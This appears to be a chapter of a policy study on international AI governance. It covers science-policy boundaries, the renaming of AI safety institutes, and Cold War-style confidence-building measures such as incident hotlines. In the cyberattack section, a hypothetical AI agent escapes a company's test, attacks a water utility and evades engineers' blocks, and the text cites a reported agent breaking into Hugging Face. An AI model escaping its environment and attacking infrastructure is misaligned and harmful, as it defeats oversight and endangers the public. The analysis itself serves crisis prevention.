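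*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three influential texts that describe the danger differently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) fears that an AI far more capable than people would pursue its own goals and wipe out humanity, and it wants governments to halt or strictly regulate AI development. The investor Marc Andreessen fears stagnation and overregulation, and wants companies to build faster. The Distributed AI Research Institute blames existing inequalities and wants marginalised communities to help shape AI systems and to be free to refuse harmful ones. Oldenburg and Papyshev worry that each story narrows the policies governments will consider. They studied one text from each camp, so their evidence covers what the camps recommend but not how governments responded.

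MIRI's text also shows a weakness in the argument, since a technical explanation of the danger need not lead to a technical remedy. MIRI traces the danger to a technical problem, an AI with the wrong goals, but still asks governments to intervene. Even the scientists in Singapore, whose rules excluded policy research, ended their 2026 report by criticising the race between great powers.

### Where scientists draw the line

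In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) used the term *boundary-work* for the way scientists publicly distinguish science from other activities, such as religion or engineering, to gain authority and money or to protect their independence.

One of his examples concerns exchange between rival blocs. In the early 1980s some American officials thought the Soviet Union was using American science to build better weapons. In August 1982 the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optics conference in San Diego, because scientists from the Soviet bloc attended such meetings. The next month a National Academy of Sciences panel argued against such controls. It distinguished basic science, which universities do to understand nature, from technology, which tells people how to make things. The panel wrote that the Soviet military had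 gained mainly from technology, through equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade, so the government should leave nearly all university research alone.

The panel also hinted that universities needed more money, and to support this it stressed how much American technology, including military technology, owed to basic science. It had drawn a clear boundary between basic science and technology when discussing secrecy, but it blurred that boundary when discussing usefulness. Gieryn did not accuse anyone of bad faith, since science really is both pure and applied and the panel was choosing whichever true description suited its purpose.

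AI scientists can describe the same research differently to different audiences. They can tell a security official who asks why a Chinese colleague should take part that research on testing models is merely measurement, while telling the ministry that funds it that the research is essential to national policy.

Officials also draw the line between technical and policy questions to suit themselves. *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed its limit on ozone in air in the late 1970s. When its scientific advisers criticised the evidence for the proposed limit, the agency turned to a friendlier committee. It argued that some matters, such as the meaning of "adverse health effect", were policy and that the advisers had no right to review them. The American Petroleum Institute sued. Doctors can measure how much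 ozone makes a runner cough, but somebody has to decide whether a cough counts as an adverse effect, and both the agency and its critics wanted to influence that decision.

At the next review, the agency let its advisers discuss the definition and consulted them at least twice. The advisers supported methods that had troubled their predecessors, although the agency had also improved those methods by then. In an earlier paper, on cancer-causing chemicals, Jasanoff wrote that scientists, officials and interest groups all use the boundary between science and policy to claim the right to interpret the evidence.

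She advised keeping the scientists' role institutionally separate from the policymakers' but letting the two groups discuss the questions that fall between their roles. The UN follows the first half of this advice more fully than the second. Its AI panel is separate, but it presents its report to governments once a year, and its co-chairs can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year. These few formal meetings leave little time to work out together what a term like "unacceptable risk" should mean.

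### When a better model does more harm

The most direct attack on the technical view of AI risk came from Roel Dobbe, an engineer at Delft University of Technology, in February 2025, a week after the first International AI Safety Report came out. The report makes no policy recommendations, but *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) raised a more basic objection, that the report looked for safety inside the software. The report's glossary defined a system as one or more models plus components such as a user interface or a content filter. This definition leaves out the people who use the system and the organisation that runs it, so it draws attention away from remedies that act on them, such as training requirements, operating procedures and bans.

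Dobbe works in *system safety*, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from the way machines, people and organisations interact. He relies on the distinction that Nancy Leveson, one of the field's pioneers, draws between reliability and safety. A single component can be reliable, meaning that it does its job nearly every time, but safety is a property of the whole system in which the component works.

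His example is facial recognition. Suppose a police force wants to pick out members of a persecuted minority in a crowd. Engineers who treat safety as a property of the model will look for errors. At first the model often identifies the wrong person, so they improve it until it rarely makes a mistake. By their tests the model is now much safer, but the minority is in more danger than before. The harm doesn't appear in their assessment because the model is working correctly.

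The weather models airlines use are sometimes wrong, but flying is still safe because crews get updated measurements and pilots train for sudden changes.

The International AI Safety Report takes more account of such cases than this suggests. Its definition of safety mentions use "for nefarious purposes", and Dobbe acknowledges that the report discusses competitive pressure and briefly recommends system safety. But the word "nefarious" would be little help at a cross-bloc meeting, because delegates would have to say whose police they meant. A technical agenda is attractive partly because it lets them avoid that conversation.

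Dobbe's principle is harder to apply to open-weight models. A company that releases one cannot control who uses it or how, so it cannot design the arrangement of people and rules around it. If the company removes instructions for making a pathogen from the training data, that protection at least comes with every copy of the model. Dobbe would probably see this difficulty as a reason for caution about general-purpose AI itself. He suggests that simpler models may be better in many settings where mistakes can be fatal. That may be good advice, but scientists could not easily give it at a meeting solely about making general-purpose models safer.

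### How the safety institutes changed their names

The government institutes that test AI models are a good case for checking the argument because they described their work as technical from the start. Any political change should therefore show up in what they tested, who used the results, or who was allowed to join.

According to TIME, Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to give governments the technical ability to evaluate the most advanced models. In May 2024 ten countries and the European Union agreed to build a network "to advance the science of AI safety". The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) shows that they also wanted evidence to inform policy, and scientific assessments to help align their policies "where appropriate".

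The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair (ANSI, *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners*, 2024). In their mission statement, the members called their institutes "technical organisations" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Shortly before the meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) had advised the network to choose urgent topics that suited the institutes' skills. One suggestion was to agree on standards for companies' safety frameworks, which is close to rule-making.

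Within 13 months, the two founding institutes and the network had all dropped the word "safety".

| Body | Original name | New name | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | February 2025 |
| American institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | June 2025 |
| Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | December 2025 |

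Days after Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the first change, under which the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and work with the Home Office and the defence ministry's laboratory. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Yet The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Rishi Sunak had explicitly included bias and misinformation in the institute's work when he set it up as prime minister in 2023. Kyle maintained that the work would not change, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had always been security. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes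 In November* had already noted that China, which attended the Bletchley summit, was missing from the international network of institutes.

The American change was more openly political. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The renamed center would test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it would also compare American AI systems with those of "adversary" countries and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) adds that the center would help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

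Commentators disagreed about how much this mattered. Carvao (2025) saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie wrote that the institute's core mission had continued under a new name. Both may be right, because an institute can keep the same tests and use them for a different purpose. If a test showed that a model could help make a nerve agent, one government might delay the model's release, while another might use the result to warn customers away from a Chinese product.

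### Who gained and who was missing

Security agencies and AI companies both gained. The British institute formed closer links with defence and policing. An American taskforce on the national security risks of AI, which includes the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, was still expanding in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The American center became AI companies' main contact in the government, and its agreements with them are voluntary. Kyle announced a partnership with Anthropic on the day he renamed the British institute.

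People worried about unfair AI lost a forum. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told The Independent that the narrower approach might leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". The research group AI Now (2025) criticised the British institute's new defence partnership, warning that advanced models have security weaknesses that could threaten the countries relying on them.

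China's absence from the network is awkward for those who support technical agendas as a way to bring rivals together. The network's agenda was technical, but its only members were the United States, its friends and a few others. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but were not among the ten members at the launch, while Kenya was, as CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) explained. It is unclear whether China wanted to join, but British policy did not make an invitation likely. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle called on "the democratic world" to keep its lead in AI. The American center's interest in "adversary" systems did not make an invitation likely either.

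The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name at a meeting in San Diego. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlighted the removal in its headline, but the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gave little explanation for it beyond "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator. In July 2026 the same ten members met again in Seoul and completed the network's first guidance for independent testers. The guidance covers how to define a test's purpose, make results comparable, get a model's best performance and keep records, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

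The narrower task probably helped keep the United States in the network while its government was rejecting global governance of AI. The International AI Safety Report, which kept "safety" in its title, lost American support two months after the network dropped the word. But the report had a Chinese adviser and the network had no Chinese member, which may have mattered more. The American center also had reason to stay in any group where governments discuss standards. And testing had been central to the network since 2024, so the members may have given up little besides the word "safety", which the United States had already removed from the name of its own institute.

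Testing advice from two institutes has brought back some of the excluded questions. Singapore's institute published advice on testing whole AI systems as people use them, as well as the models inside them, which answers part of Dobbe's criticism. The French institute advised testers with limited resources to begin by asking what decision a test will inform, and for whom, which requires them to think about policy before measuring anything.

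### Silence, denial and credibility

Defenders of a technical agenda can accept that it is political and still think it is right. Isidor Rabi's exclusion of reactors from CERN was a political choice, and without it the laboratory might never have been founded. A critic who finds that an agenda has political effects still has to show that those effects are bad, or that another agenda would have had better ones.

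A host can also stay silent on a subject without denying that it matters. The institute was silent on bias, but Kyle told Parliament that his department dealt with it "in other places" and gave the example of the fairness innovation challenge, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025). Lutnick's remark about censorship came closer to denial, because it implied that some of the earlier concerns had never been legitimate. Silence is harmless only if another body covers the subject and has enough power and money to act. Birtwistle said it was unclear whether the British government still had a plan for the risks it had removed from the institute's work. Singapore has a better defence, because it took the subject of rules to the UN General Assembly.

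Scientists most often reply that they lose credibility when they go beyond their expertise. Jasanoff partly agreed. She thought that representatives of industry and environmental groups could weaken a scientific committee, because its main job is to certify that the science is sound and political ties make that certification less convincing.

Her cases suggest, however, that scientists can recommend a policy without losing trust. In the 1980s a panel advised the US Food and Drug Administration on sulfites, preservatives that had caused severe and sometimes fatal allergic reactions. The panel first proposed warning labels. After a public meeting with consumers, food companies and scientists, it recommended banning sulfites from some foods, such as fresh produce on salad bars. The agency followed the advice, and no serious opposition arose.

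Another panel kept more strictly to the science and fared worse. It judged the animal studies on Alar, a chemical that regulates plant growth, too flawed to justify a ban, so the EPA asked the manufacturer for more tests. Environmentalists suspected the panel of siding with industry. When the new tests apparently confirmed that Alar could cause cancer, the public preferred an environmental group's assessment to the agency's. Listening to all sides in public seems to have protected the sulfite panel better than scientific caution protected the Alar panel.

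The agency had asked for the sulfite panel's advice, an advantage that AI scientists may lack. Scientists who recommended a limit on AI to Washington and Beijing might be giving advice that neither government wanted.

### Should a research conference discuss policy?

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University wants AI researchers to take that risk. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposed that the field's leading conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, work out where scientists agree on policy. He argued that many researchers produce evidence and that the International AI Safety Report summarises it well, but that no established body helped scientists agree on what the evidence means for policy. He wrote this before the UN created its panel.

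He would start with two questions governments already need help answering. One is which tests of a model to trust. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to run evaluations that reflect the "state of the art", but experts have not agreed on what that is. The other is how to decide which models a rule should cover. President Biden ordered developers to report certain test results for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials can measure computing power reliably, but it may be a poor guide to danger. They can learn more about the risk from data on how people use a released model, but that data is harder to obtain. Scientists could compare such measures and perhaps combine them.

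To try the idea with little effort, Bommasani suggested a year-round working group, a special category for papers, and public debates with surveys of researchers' opinions before and after the conference. Organisers of cross-bloc meetings could easily copy the surveys to find out whether Chinese and American participants had come to agree or had only accepted the same text.

Bommasani expects many researchers to object that NeurIPS is a place for science and should leave policy alone. He replies that the conference already accepts papers on AI policy, that its peer review already helps scientists form a consensus, and that its scope has grown since 1987. These are good reasons to think that policy would not be out of place at NeurIPS, but weaker reasons to think that NeurIPS would handle it well.

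One difficulty is that the conference depends heavily on funding from AI companies, and a threshold can determine which of them a law covers. Bommasani thinks rules on conflicts of interest, like those for reviewing papers, could manage the problem, but a company has far more at stake in a law than in a rejected paper. Another is that groups seeking consensus tend to settle on the most likely outcomes and play down extreme ones. Bommasani acknowledges that critics have made this complaint about the IPCC, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A conference could therefore reach a sensible consensus on testing while saying almost nothing about catastrophe.

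Bommasani also draws a boundary, leaving out questions such as whether regulating AI is a good idea at present, because the answers depend on ideology more than expertise. This is boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, though his line is closer to policy than the one his opponents would draw. It is useful for a neutral host because rival governments may let their scientists compare ways of measuring danger even when they would not let them discuss who should have to stop developing AI.

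### From "not neutral" to "always include rules"

The argument about competing descriptions refutes a host's claim that a technical agenda is neutral, because every agenda leaves something out and somebody benefits from the omission. But the same is true of a governance agenda. A treaty conference gives authority to diplomats and lawyers, and one about red lines for the most powerful models may ignore the accurate facial recognition system that worries Dobbe. Political effects are therefore not enough to condemn an agenda, since every agenda has them.

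A critic who wants governance on every agenda also has to show that the participants have no better place to discuss rules, and that raising the subject would not drive away people whose agreement matters. Whether governance belongs on the agenda can change even for the same group. In 2024 the network of institutes could probably have discussed rules for AI companies without losing a member, but a year later the American government might well have walked out. A host who decides to leave rules out can say so in the invitation and tell guests where else to raise them.

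## Confidence-building measures

Governments that refuse to limit their AI systems may still agree to warn each other when one goes wrong. Such an agreement is a *confidence-building measure*, a step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting what the rival may have. For example, arms control might cap a country's missile stockpile, while a confidence-building measure might have the country announce a test launch so that nobody mistakes it for an attack. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that such measures work through transparency and cooperation rather than agreed limits. They suspect it is too early for arms control on AI because governments are still deciding how they want to use it.

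Confidence-building measures and arms control overlap in practice. *AI and International Stability* (2021), written by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, lists four common types of confidence-building measure: sharing information, admitting inspectors or observers, "rules of the road" for armed forces that encounter each other, and limits on military readiness and operations. The last type restricts armed forces, but only their activities, such as the size of their exercises.

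### Four Cold War agreements

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, which carried typed messages, not calls. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and American carrier aircraft took off to help it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why the aircraft were flying towards the fighting. Soviet officers tracking them might otherwise have concluded that the United States was joining the war.

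American and Soviet warships used to harass each other, for example by steering across each other's path. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, stop aiming guns in mock attacks and signal their intentions. The two navies met every year to review complaints, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had ended most other military contact. It is uncertain how much the agreement achieved. In 2021 CNAS referred to its "perceived success", but Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, judged that it had only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict.

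The rules for armies in Europe went further. An army can assemble for a surprise attack under cover of an exercise, so a large exercise near a border alarms the neighbours. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states, including the members of both blocs, promised to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. Inviting observers was optional. In 1981, while Moscow was pressing Poland's government to suppress the Solidarity trade union, the Soviet Union held an exercise of about 100,000 troops in its western regions. Its advance notice left out the number of troops, and no other country had the right to count them.

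The same states agreed on stricter rules in Stockholm in September 1986. They lowered the notification threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, doubled the notice period to 42 days, and required states to invite observers to exercises of 17,000 troops or more. Any state that doubted another's compliance could also demand an inspection. The other state had to admit the inspectors within 36 hours, but did not have to accept more than three inspections a year. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

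Moscow had offered the same quota of three inspections in the 1960 test ban talks, and Washington had rejected it as too low. Three were probably enough in 1986 because 13,000 soldiers are much harder to hide than a small underground explosion. The Stockholm rules did not require any state to cut its troops or tanks.

Later agreements had mixed results. India and China fought on their border in 2020 despite several measures meant to prevent fighting there. But both sides mostly kept their promise not to use firearms, and CNAS thinks this probably reduced deaths. In 1998 and 2014, the United States and China signed agreements on military encounters at sea and in the air, but incidents continued.

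### Proposals for military AI

*The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, 2020) proposed the Cold War measures as a model for managing the risks of military AI, and Horowitz and Scharre drew up a list the following year. One of their main concerns is an incident that nobody ordered. If an autonomous boat rams a patrol ship in disputed waters, the other navy may not know whether an admiral gave the order or the software malfunctioned. The software may also have correctly followed instructions that its programmers wrote for a different situation.

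One detailed proposal is an autonomous incidents agreement, based on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Countries would tell each other about autonomous systems they send into disputed areas, agree on how those systems should behave, and keep a channel open for questions and complaints. They would lose some secrecy about their deployments. Rivals could check compliance with the rules on behaviour without seeing any code, for example by watching whether a drone keeps its distance. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, also recommended confidence-building measures on military AI and cited the 1972 agreement.

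A rival could check some of the other proposals much more easily than others:

- *Markings.* Autonomous vehicles would carry lights, paint or a radio signal to show how much they decide for themselves. This costs little, but a rival cannot see the software, so a navy could mark its boats falsely. Even honest markings could mislead, since operators have sometimes misunderstood their own machines.
- *Closed areas.* Countries would keep autonomous weapons out of certain places, such as the flight paths of airliners. A neighbour could watch for aircraft and ships that break the rule, if it can tell which ones are autonomous. But a government may fear that staying out of disputed waters weakens its claim to them.
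- *Information on testing.* Armed forces would publish how they test AI systems before using them. Outsiders could not easily confirm that they follow these procedures.
- *Human control of nuclear weapons.* Nuclear powers would promise that only people can decide on a launch, and that they will not arm crewless bombers or submarines with nuclear weapons. A country that fears losing its leaders in a first strike would give up the option of automatic retaliation. Rivals could not inspect its launch procedure, though they might spot a crewless bomber.

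The promise about crewless bombers and submarines limits what a country may have, so it is really arms control. Countries would give up little by making it, because as far as Horowitz and Scharre knew in 2021, no nuclear power had such weapons in service.

Sharing information on testing could also help a rival build better weapons. CNAS advises governments to weigh this against the danger that a rival's unreliable AI accidentally starts a war, but does not try to determine which risk is worse.

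### Measures that involve companies

In 2023 OpenAI and a security research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on confidence-building measures for the general-purpose models that companies build. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The named contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but nobody from a Chinese organisation. The paper discusses the limits of most of the measures below, and the other limits listed follow from how each measure works.

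| Measure | What the parties exchange | What it costs | Can a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Messages in a crisis about who or what acted | Little money, but an official may have to admit a mistake | Each side can test the line but cannot make the other answer |
| Incident sharing | Reports of accidents, misuse and near misses | Staff, and some risk to trade secrets and users' privacy | Only if the incident left traces that the rival can see |
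| Transparency reports | A model's intended uses, limits and test results | Some secrecy about what the model can do | Hardly, without access to the model |
| Content provenance | Labels showing that AI made an image or text, and which system | Money, and the ability to deny having made it | Yes, if the label is there and genuine |
| Joint red teaming | Attempts to make a model misbehave | Access to the model, and knowledge of its weaknesses | Yes, for the model supplied |
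| Table-top exercises | How each side would respond to an imagined crisis | Time, and some knowledge of its procedures | No, since players may act differently in a real crisis |
| Shared tests and data | Test questions, and requests that a model should refuse | Legal risk, if the data concern weapons | Yes, by running the tests |

Transparency reports are difficult to check because they often describe the original version of a model, while the company releases a version that further training has made safer. Outsiders cannot confirm the reported results by testing the released version. A military rival would also have reason to exaggerate or hide its model's abilities. Shoker and colleagues therefore recommend combining these reports with joint red teaming, in which people from both sides try to make the model do something dangerous.

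Labels on AI-generated content could matter in a crisis. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. But a forger can remove a hidden label from a text by rewording it, or from some images by compressing the file. Forgers can also add one to a genuine recording so that people dismiss it as fake. A government could still promise to label any AI content it uses in its diplomacy, without waiting for a rival to agree.

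Sharing tests raises the same problems as other joint research on evaluations. American law restricts giving foreigners certain information about weapons, so many companies test only with information that the law does not control. Shoker and colleagues suggest a less sensitive alternative, in which each government publicly names the office that must approve a worrying military use of AI. A rival would then know whom to ask without learning anything about the technology.

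The workshop participants had less success finding reasons for countries to take part. One idea was to offer access to shared data to states that accept monitoring, but the participants recognised that this might not attract the United States or China, which have plenty of their own data.

### A cyberattack of unclear origin

The 2023 workshop left out cyberattacks because other forums already dealt with them. In 2016 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which grew out of the Helsinki process, encouraged regular consultations to ease tensions over cyber incidents. The OSCE and the United Nations also promote national contact points. Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) note in *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* that some observers think these measures mainly repeat what technical staff were already doing. An AI channel could use the same contacts, but it would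 have to handle incidents in which software may have acted without anyone's orders.

Suppose a program starts shutting down pumps at a Chinese water company and finds a new way in whenever engineers block it. It seems to be an American AI model running on rented servers in Virginia. Chinese investigators can think of four explanations. An American intelligence agency may be attacking, or criminals may be using an American model. An AI agent may have escaped from a company's test, as the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face did. Or a third country may be using American servers to start a quarrel between China and the United States.

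Suppose first that the two governments have no agreed channel. Chinese diplomats call the State Department, where the official on duty has heard nothing. If the agent did escape from a test, the company may consult its lawyers before telling anyone. The American government denies responsibility, but this doesn't reassure China because a guilty government would also deny it. China's cyber forces, expecting a second attack, break into American power networks so they can retaliate. By Monday morning, American defenders have found the intruders and, knowing nothing about the pumps, concluded that China is preparing an attack.

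Suppose the two governments agreed in advance on which incidents to report, who answers at night, what a message must contain and how soon a reply is due. Their agreement covers any AI system that damages essential services abroad, and requires an acknowledgement within one hour and a first report within six. The Chinese duty office sends the times of the attack, the addresses of the servers and a sample of the code. Its American counterpart acknowledges the message and contacts the owner of the servers and the leading AI companies. In the fifth hour, one company discovers that an agent left its test environment on Friday. The American office reports this, has the servers shut down and explains how to recognise other copies of the agent. Chinese engineers can confirm that the attack has stopped and that the description matches the code they found.

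China still cannot confirm that the story is true. An intelligence agency could have launched the attack, then stopped it and blamed a company. But within hours, the channel gives China a plausible explanation and a sign of good faith, and so a reason to stay out of the American power network that night. If the American office had found nothing by the sixth hour, it could have reported that, which is still more useful than silence. A false report would also carry some risk for the government that sent it. According to an article in Lawfare, lying is easier without rules that let other states name and shame the offender.

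The channel would work only if officials could get answers from companies at any hour, but the alert system that the United States proposed in September 2026 gave companies no role. The channel would also suit accidents and crimes better than attacks by governments. Shoker and colleagues observe that states often prefer methods that are hard to trace, so a government that plans to use AI for secret attacks would probably want to exclude such attacks from the agreement.

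### What rivals have agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up much by agreeing. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise in 2022, and states would normally accept such a rule only if it matched their own plans. For the same reason, CNAS had argued in 2021 that cheating on such a rule would do little damage to the other side. The agreement has no means of verification. Its main benefit is that it discourages systems like Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built to pass on an order for nuclear retaliation if its leaders were dead.

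Biden and Xi's promise that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons also leaves room for AI in the systems that warn of an attack. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm and reported a malfunction. Horowitz worries that a future officer might trust an AI system too much to do the same. A human would still make the decision, but based on a false warning.

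Unofficial talks have covered more subjects than official ones, but are less binding. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, held four dialogues between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. In one scenario the experts discussed, an AI system that advises naval commanders mistakes a civilian ship for a military one, and the countries involved have no standard way to contact each other. In another, about an AI-enabled weapon in a land war, they considered whether its designers, its operators or their superiors were responsible for unintended harm.

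CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (April 2026) records agreement on a gradual approach in which countries would prioritise technical problems such as bias and unreliability while improving how they share information about incidents. The experts also wanted to slow down some AI-assisted decisions so that people have time to think. They did not publish a draft notification rule, and their next step was more dialogue, with defence and foreign policy officials as observers. That is a modest result for four meetings, though agreeing on the scenarios may help whoever drafts a rule later.

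INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) contains 20 proposals from experts on AI and biology, who met through a dialogue on military AI that CNAS runs with INHR, an organisation based in Geneva and the United States. Chinese, American, Russian and Indian organisations, among others, endorsed the proposals. Two are confidence-building measures, under which each government would name an agency as its technical contact for other governments, and countries would regularly share information about threats. Most of the rest concern what governments should do at home, such as requiring safety tests of the riskiest models and making suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders. Chinese and Russian participants stayed in the dialogue as it expanded from military AI to domestic regulation, although, as at Pugwash, they spoke only for themselves.

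The main official step of 2026 was the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reported that, in announcing the incident channel, the White House wrote of "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while China's State Council wrote of "AI incidents". Both meant AI, but the officials who run the channel will need a more exact definition. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

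### Between research and red lines

Confidence-building measures mainly involve three of the five kinds of question that an AI meeting can discuss: risk thresholds and test standards, verification methods, and commitments. Deciding which incidents to report means setting a risk threshold, and shared tests need a common standard. The Stockholm inspections were a method of verification, and a tool that detects watermarks could be another. Incident reports may also add to research results, but that is not their main purpose.

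A promise to notify a rival is fairly easy to obtain, because the government promises only to send a message and can go on developing whatever it likes. The November 2024 statement goes further because it forbids something.

A neutral host that cannot get American and Chinese officials to discuss limits on AI could still invite them to a table-top exercise about an attack on a water company. The players would have to decide when to call the other side and what to tell it. They would answer several governance questions, though only for an imaginary case and without either government accepting a rule. The host could also invite company employees, who would know how long it takes to trace a missing agent.

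### Do they replace limits or prepare for them?

Leaders can use confidence-building measures to avoid harder decisions. When Trump agreed to the alert channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. The channel lets both governments show that they have acted on AI risk while their companies carry on as before. But this is a serious criticism only if the governments would otherwise have accepted limits, and Trump's remark suggests that his would not have.

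The measures can also fail when countries most need them. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Researchers whom Shoker and colleagues cite offered different explanations. Chinese officers may have believed that crisis lines encourage Americans to take more risks near China, or no officer may have wanted the blame for passing on bad news. Regular practice would not change the belief about risk-taking, but it might reduce the fear of blame, because officials who use a line every week for routine notices would have less to explain when they answer it in a crisis.

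Confidence-building measures can correct a mistaken fear of attack, but they cannot stop a government that wants war. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document, the successor to the Stockholm rules, to ask Russia to explain the troops on their shared border. Russia did not answer, and less than two weeks later it invaded, as Ukraine had feared. Russia's silence was of some use as one more warning to other governments.

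Openness can be risky even in peacetime. A company that reports a near miss reveals that its safeguards failed, and a rival may learn how to make them fail again. Horowitz expects the United States to be especially cautious because it fears that China will overtake it in AI. He thinks the easiest information to share would improve safety without improving abilities, as the nuclear locks of the 1960s did, but he says it is unclear how this could work technically. Governments could at least report how to block a system without explaining how it failed, much as the US government warned of weak encryption without revealing how to break it.

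Supporters reply that such measures create habits and offices that later limits depend on. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues from past cases that steps taken now, including regular dialogue with competitors, could make later AI arms control more likely to succeed. Events in the late 1980s partly support this. The Soviet Union accepted compulsory inspections at talks in Stockholm in 1986, and much more intrusive ones the following year in the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. In September 1987, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, staffed offices that would exchange notices such as warnings of missile launches. When they signed the missile treaty three months later, they assigned these centres to pass on the notifications it required.

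The measures may not have caused the treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted better relations with the West and would probably have accepted missile inspections without the example of Stockholm. But the negotiators could use the centres instead of inventing a new system, much as the test-ban negotiators could use the seismologists' trial network.

The offices that exchange missile launch notices can also keep operating after limits on weapons end. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, but said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. New START expired in February 2026.
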